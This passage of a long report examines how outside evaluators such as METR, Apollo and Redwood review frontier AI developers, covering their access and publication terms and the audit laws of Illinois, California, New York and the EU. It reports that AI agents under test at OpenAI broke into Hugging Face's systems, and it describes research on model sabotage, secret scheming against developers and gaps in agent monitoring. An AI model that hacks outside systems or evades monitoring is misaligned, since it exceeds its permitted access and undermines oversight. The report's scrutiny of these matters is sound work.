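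- Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never answered the question directly, even after Anthropic followed up.

METR also argued that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI research could still accelerate dramatically if a model carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction. Anthropic had assumed that a model would be able to automate AI research before it could automate other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted the company to argue for it.

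METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate a dangerous field of research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so.

That second reason applied only because the review came late. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR formally began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May, about three months after the release (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

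Three months of safe use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous in this way, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had adequate grounds for its conclusion in February, before anyone had that experience. METR said that if it had reviewed the same document before release, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical. It might then have had a chance to change the decision. By May, it could only assess a decision that Anthropic had already made.

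The timing was similar for METR's other review of Opus 4.6, which covered sabotage by the model. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's May review led Anthropic to plan a correction to its Risk Report. METR expected the correction to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the main question, so it wrote an updated review that dropped one significant objection and one minor one. It published both versions and recommended the original, so that a later correction would not hide what Anthropic had first written. The correction would make the survey results accurate, but the remaining 15 answers would still mean only "below 50%". METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such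 as "below 1%", and whether Anthropic follows that advice will be better evidence of METR's influence than the correction.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing any of this. Their agreement gave Anthropic a general veto and the power to redact sensitive information, but it used neither. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people would have wondered why no review appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

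Outside reviewers' influence also depends on someone requesting the next review. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, could request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail. They show how much a developer can shape a review before receiving any advice.

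The agreement covered seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, about what the agents had done and why. It excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent another incident, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators therefore had no mandate to recommend what OpenAI should do next, so the company had no such recommendations to overrule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI covered some of the excluded matters in its own 37-page account, published the same day. The investigators had not seen that account and could not vouch for it.

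OpenAI planned for the three to spend two days at its offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days in the middle of the month. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity. On the third, OpenAI gave them a further set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

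The investigators got more than OpenAI first offered because they stayed and explained what was missing. OpenAI had good reasons to agree. It already held the transcripts, and a report describing large gaps in the evidence would have reassured the public less. The investigators thought the fuller data made their findings much stronger, and they praised OpenAI's staff for their openness. They still could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

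OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, but the investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They could also say at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to thirty. The private version had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of those they could not quote. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. Reuters reported that evaluators and developers were still arguing over control of publication that October.

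METR and Redwood took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free in the analysis. They worried mainly about access, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that a report could discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this concern had affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

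An engineer with fifty clients can risk losing one by being strict. But very few companies build the most advanced AI models, and each can see how an evaluator has treated the others. Even an unpaid evaluator could lose access to several companies after a harsh report on one, and the report could make those companies warier of other evaluators too.

Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned how narrow the terms were. Withdrawing would have kept their names off a report that OpenAI could present as independent scrutiny, but it would also have left the public with only the company's account of the attack. Nobody outside the company would have seen the roughly one thousand transcripts that the investigators received on their final visit.

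The three investigators admitted that worry about whether they would be invited back put pressure on them, so readers can make some allowance for it. Readers can't tell how much to allow, because they have no report written by the same people without that worry to compare it with.

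## What rights do evaluators inside AI companies have?

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood needed a new invitation from OpenAI each time they found a gap in the evidence. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, could in principle look for the missing records itself. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after the investigators published their report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By December, METR had roughly this kind of access at Anthropic, and four organisations had narrower access at OpenAI.

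### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators, which it calls assessors. It added that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies could protect sensitive information. These conditions left much open to dispute. An evaluator with a fixed scope may have to ask permission to follow up on something odd, while an employee usually would not.

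Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch problems that arise during training or while the company's own staff use the model. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model, and testing the model alone cannot check those. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the Hugging Face break-in, which happened long before any final test, supports the conclusion.

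Evaluators also published their minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In the bargaining model, such a letter can raise W, how much a company loses when a reviewer leaves, because a company that dismisses one evaluator will struggle to hire another good one on weaker terms. This works only if the evaluators hold to their conditions and the company can't find a respectable firm that never signed.

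### Who has the last word on a report?

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the promises. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would have observed the evaluators as they worked. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

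The fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competing developers. But evaluators may need to reveal secrets to support their findings. If a model behaves badly because of how the company trained it, an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the training. The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator that can work with only one company has more to lose from offending it.

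Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

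Reuters had also seen the type of contract the companies already used with some evaluators, which could bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. A company that can decide what counts as confidential under such a contract may not need a veto over the report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. A week later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Reuters also described three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing.

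| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Anthropic's approval before publication | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Permitted redactions | Unknown | Some; exact categories unknown | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture |
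| Right to dispute redactions in public | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Who is in it | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Nobody named | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic generally withholds details of model architecture, the design of the network, because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will try to share them, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. The six must also keep their work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

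Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Suppose METR concludes that a model is likely to sabotage its successor, and part of the evidence concerns the model's architecture. Anthropic can remove the architectural details but not the conclusion. If METR considers the cut excessive, it can tell readers so, but it can't reveal what was removed. This is a large improvement on the earlier agreement, which covered METR's review of the February Risk Report and gave Anthropic a general veto that it chose not to use.

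SecureBio has a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

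Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners are sent by a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself, and METR cannot penalise anyone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators working inside a company still need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He also wrote that OpenAI had not told him what he had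 said wrong or when.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three fired employees warned in a letter that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

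OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details in that statement. OpenAI had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

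Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have good reason to punish an employee who gives the evaluator material outside the agreed terms. However, employees who don't know which rule the three broke may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. A written list of what staff may share would reduce this risk and make a breach easier to prove.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

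### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive form of embedding from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

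On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the tasks:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
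- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses late in training.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

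Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. It chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

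Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation without confirmation. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo has to find independent proof, such as a log, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, and a formal statement makes OpenAI answerable for its accuracy. But asking for the statement may reveal who talked, so an engineer may prefer to stay silent.

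Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak said Altman had overpromised "employee-like access" and that the company wanted to walk this back quietly. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

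The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who needed approval to speak to most colleagues and couldn't read their messages would struggle to do her job. Still, Apollo's power to report a refusal is useful, and METR's freedom to set priorities within a training run is much better than the seven fixed questions of the Hugging Face investigation.

Evaluators' rights inside Google are harder to establish. In an exercise in early 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four made further redactions that were important to the conclusions, except where the report noted them. Google also signed the White House accord on independent evaluation. But the exercise assessed a single month, and the accord did not say how companies should conduct reviews,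 so neither gives an evaluator a lasting right to work inside Google. Any other terms Google has agreed to are unknown.

### What happens after a rejected recommendation?

Access and publication rights help an evaluator find a problem and tell people about it, but they don't determine what happens if the company rejects the evaluator's advice. In the table, "unknown" means that public accounts of the agreement don't cover the point, though the contracts may.

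| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company respond in writing? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the evaluator take the matter to the board? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does the evaluator have protection from termination? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does access continue during a dispute? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the pilot lasts four months |
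| Can the evaluator tell the public? | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, subject to redactions and the rule on employee discussions |

If METR advised Anthropic to stop using a model internally until it had fixed a fault, and Anthropic declined, METR could publish its finding and presumably its advice. That would raise q, the chance of discovery. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have to explain its refusal. OpenAI replied in writing to the advice on gpt-oss, but it did so voluntarily.

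In their open letter, the evaluators asked for protection from retaliation, so the lack of stated terms on termination matters. METR has some informal protection at Anthropic, because the company announced the arrangement with great publicity and would have to explain a sudden end to it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI expires after four months. If OpenAI disliked Apollo's findings, it could decline to offer another term, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from an ordinary change of plan.

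### Payment and other business

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR largely meets this standard. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It takes no payment for its evaluations, so offending a company would risk its access but not its income.

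The consulting company Accenture was Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, working through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The open letter argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

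Accenture's many other clients give it a reason to be strict, but it also has the joint business to protect, just as Enron's auditor had consulting income to protect. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. In October it said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

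Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thought its work for OpenAI looked a lot like contracting.

### How the agreements compare with the January proposal

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, had outlined a possible stronger system with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best practice at the time, and the paper recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor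 would be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody has formally graded the new agreements, but METR's access at Anthropic appears close to level 2. It covers company practices as well as models, and METR can check what managers tell it against internal records. OpenAI's agreements fit level 2 less well, because each assessor has a limited task and Apollo must sometimes rely on the company to confirm what employees say. Four assessors may be able to examine more than one could if they can share their findings, but it is not known whether OpenAI allows this.

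Brundage and colleagues also wanted auditors to be able to change the scope of an audit when new problems emerged. Companies could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, could receive the full report even if the public saw only a redacted one. Sending them the full report would let an evaluator bypass the managers who rejected its advice, without making the company's secrets public. This right would also be the easiest to add to the existing agreements.

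The paper proposed disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and standard terms to prevent opinion shopping. It also proposed an independent body to set standards for auditors and disqualify bad ones. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and each sets many of its own terms. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators and would gain from a larger market for audits, but the Gujarat trial supports their concern about companies choosing their own auditors.

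### METR's October and November reviews

Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October, and METR published its first review since then on 20 October. The review covered the part of the August Risk Report about models pursuing harmful aims in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had presumably done much of the work under earlier terms, since it published only five days after the announcement.

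On 5 November, METR reviewed the section on automated research and reported the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

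These figures don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with how fast the same work would go without AI. METR compared the pace of improvement with the pace before October 2025, and it had several more weeks of data. The public still learned something from METR's result that it could not have learned from the released models, because the investigators had seen the scores of unreleased ones.

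Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report, and METR told readers that the missing material included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR reported no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore could not check one of the report's most important conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the results.

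Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a better reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, and the published findings were unflattering for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the same argument would justify hiding the most important evidence in almost any future report on the subject.

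The November investigation does not fully test the new rights either. McCandlish said it began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The investigation does show that Anthropic would let METR publish an unwelcome finding shortly before a planned public share sale, when investors were paying close attention.

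Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the published estimate. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. That report would be the natural place for Anthropic to explain any disagreement with Cotra, but nothing known about METR's agreement obliges the company to answer her.

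## What must an AI developer do by law after an adverse audit?

American AI law would not have required Anthropic to answer Cotra either. Illinois has passed the country's first law requiring large AI developers to hire outside auditors, but the audits start in 2028, and a developer that disagrees with its auditor will not have to reply or fix anything. The European Union does not require developers to hire auditors, but its officials can order them to make a dangerous model safer or take it off the market.

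### Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with affiliated companies, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its policy for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

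Each year from the same date, the developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied. The auditor needs relevant technical expertise, and its fee can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify a firm. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial there, and it can hire a different firm every year without telling anyone why.

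The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep what it learns confidential. The audit report must describe any material departure from the requirements, the reasons for it, and any recommendations for improving compliance.

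The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy. The Act doesn't require developers to give them the unredacted report. It does exempt any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one.

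Compulsory publication improves on the contracts that gave AI developers a veto. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own accounts of their compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed a policy it wrote itself, so a company with a strict policy could fail even though it is safer than one that easily passes with a weak policy.

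The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't commission an audit, doesn't publish a required document, makes misleading statements about its compliance or breaks its own framework. Rejecting an auditor's recommendation is not in itself a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

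### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Illinois copied much of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also describe how they use outsiders to assess risks, but they don't have to submit to an audit.

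New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules and the same maximum penalties as Illinois. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. In both, an outside reviewer's adverse report could be evidence that a developer had broken its policy, but it would not by itself require the developer to do anything.

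California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge developers market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations with conflicts of interest, poor records or lax security.

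No developer has to hire one of these organisations. But if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit met a recognised standard is relevant, though not decisive. This gives developers a reason to commission audits. It may also give them a reason to act on the results, because a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained an ignored warning would use it against them.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must give its report to the company it audited and may not seek a job there during the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register.

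Both laws regulate how auditors behave, but an auditor can still lose a client for being honest. The threat of removal did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old rules. That threat may work better in California if the state checks audits itself or if customers care who signed them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model presumptively belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale harms the models could cause), and report serious incidents. They can do the testing themselves.

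The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that goes further. Developers can sign the code to show how they meet their duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories agree that qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. They may skip outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer normally chooses and pays the evaluator. It must include any available outside reports, subject to confidentiality, in the safety report it sends to the Commission's AI Office, and it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office can therefore compare the developer's reasons with the evaluator's, but the developer does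 not have to reply to the evaluator.

Signatories of the code also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent researchers who test a released model in good faith and publish what they find. Researchers must follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety to keep this protection. In most cases, a developer can delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

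Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

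A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments:

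- internal controls to monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- an independent external auditor to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive the auditor's reports.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee is supposed to enforce repairs. On paper, the accord deals with an adverse report more directly than the Illinois law does, because the report reaches directors who can overrule the managers. At Peach Bottom, INPO had to appeal to the directors on its own initiative. But nobody outside the company can make the committee act, and President Trump called the accord only "morally binding".

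On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The published terms do not specify whether anyone outside a company will see the auditor's report, or what happens if the company replaces the auditor.

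The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. It might treat a broken promise to hire an auditor as deceptive, depending on what the company had told its customers. It would find it much harder to challenge a company for giving little weight to the auditor's advice, since the companies did not promise to follow it.

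The FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill before Congress in late October according to Crowell & Moring, would also cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). If Congress passed a law with audits at least as strict as Illinois's, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead.

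### How the rules compare

The table covers the enacted laws and the accord. California's column combines SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| | Illinois | California | New York | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the main rules apply? | Audits from 2028 | SB 53 since January 2026; auditor register by 2029 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
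| Must the developer have an outside audit? | Yes, yearly | No | No | No, but the code normally calls for outside testing | Promised |
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, if it wants one | Developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | Company |
| Who receives the full report? | Developer | Developer | No rule | Developer; the Commission can demand it | Board committee |
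| Must the developer answer or fix a finding? | No | No | No | It must answer the Commission and obey its orders | Board committee is meant to enforce repairs |
| Who can order a change? | Nobody under this Act | Nobody under these laws | Nobody under this Act | The Commission | The company's board |
| What protects the reviewer? | Fee can't depend on the result | Fee rule for designated organisations | No specific protection | EU whistleblower law; the code's ban on retaliation | No stated protection |
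| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Following one finding through the law

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every session in which an AI agent runs code inside the company. In February 2028, its auditor finds that the monitor misses 8% of sessions because one research group runs its agents on separate machines. Closing the gap would cost $10 million. The developer replies that those machines hold nothing important and that its framework was never meant to cover them.

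Under Illinois law, the auditor can record the gap as a departure from the framework, include the developer's explanation and recommend extending the monitor. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It might redact the location of the unmonitored machines, since an attacker could use it, and perhaps the 8% figure. The attorney general would then know that the auditor had found a breach, but might not know how serious it was.

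The developer can now leave the gap open or rewrite its framework to exclude the separate machines. If it rewrites the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the auditor's agreement. The next audit would test the developer against the weaker framework. The change wouldn't erase the earlier breach, but the developer could receive a clean report in 2029 after an adverse one in 2028 without monitoring any more sessions.

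If the attorney general sues, a judge decides whether the developer broke its framework, and the auditor's report is only evidence. A first violation costs at most $1 million. In the bargaining model, C is $10 million and D is $1 million, so the developer would refuse even if the attorney general was certain to sue and win, unless it expected to lose another $9 million from worried customers or investors. The maximum penalties for one violation a year over three years would total only $7 million. A judge might count many violations in a single year, which could raise the total. If not, the developer would be in the same position as the Centralia Coal Company, which found fines cheaper than repairs.

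That penalty is the last step under the AI safety Act, which gives nobody the power to order the developer to extend the monitor. The Act leaves other laws in force, so the attorney general could look for a stronger remedy under those, such as consumer-protection law if the developer had misled its customers.

If the developer also sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can read the redacted Illinois report and demand the full one. It can also ask why the developer considers the gap acceptable, and the Commission can fine the developer for giving misleading answers. The Commission can also arrange its own evaluation of the model.

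The Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk only if the evaluation raised a serious concern about systemic risk, for instance by showing that the model could use the unmonitored machines to attack other companies. A broken promise about monitoring would not be enough. The Commission could then discuss the problem with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offered. If the talks failed, it could require the developer to close the monitoring gap or withdraw the model from the European market.

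If the developer's turnover is €20 billion, refusing would then cost more than the repair, because even a 2% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €12 million. The developer could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, but it would probably extend the monitor first.

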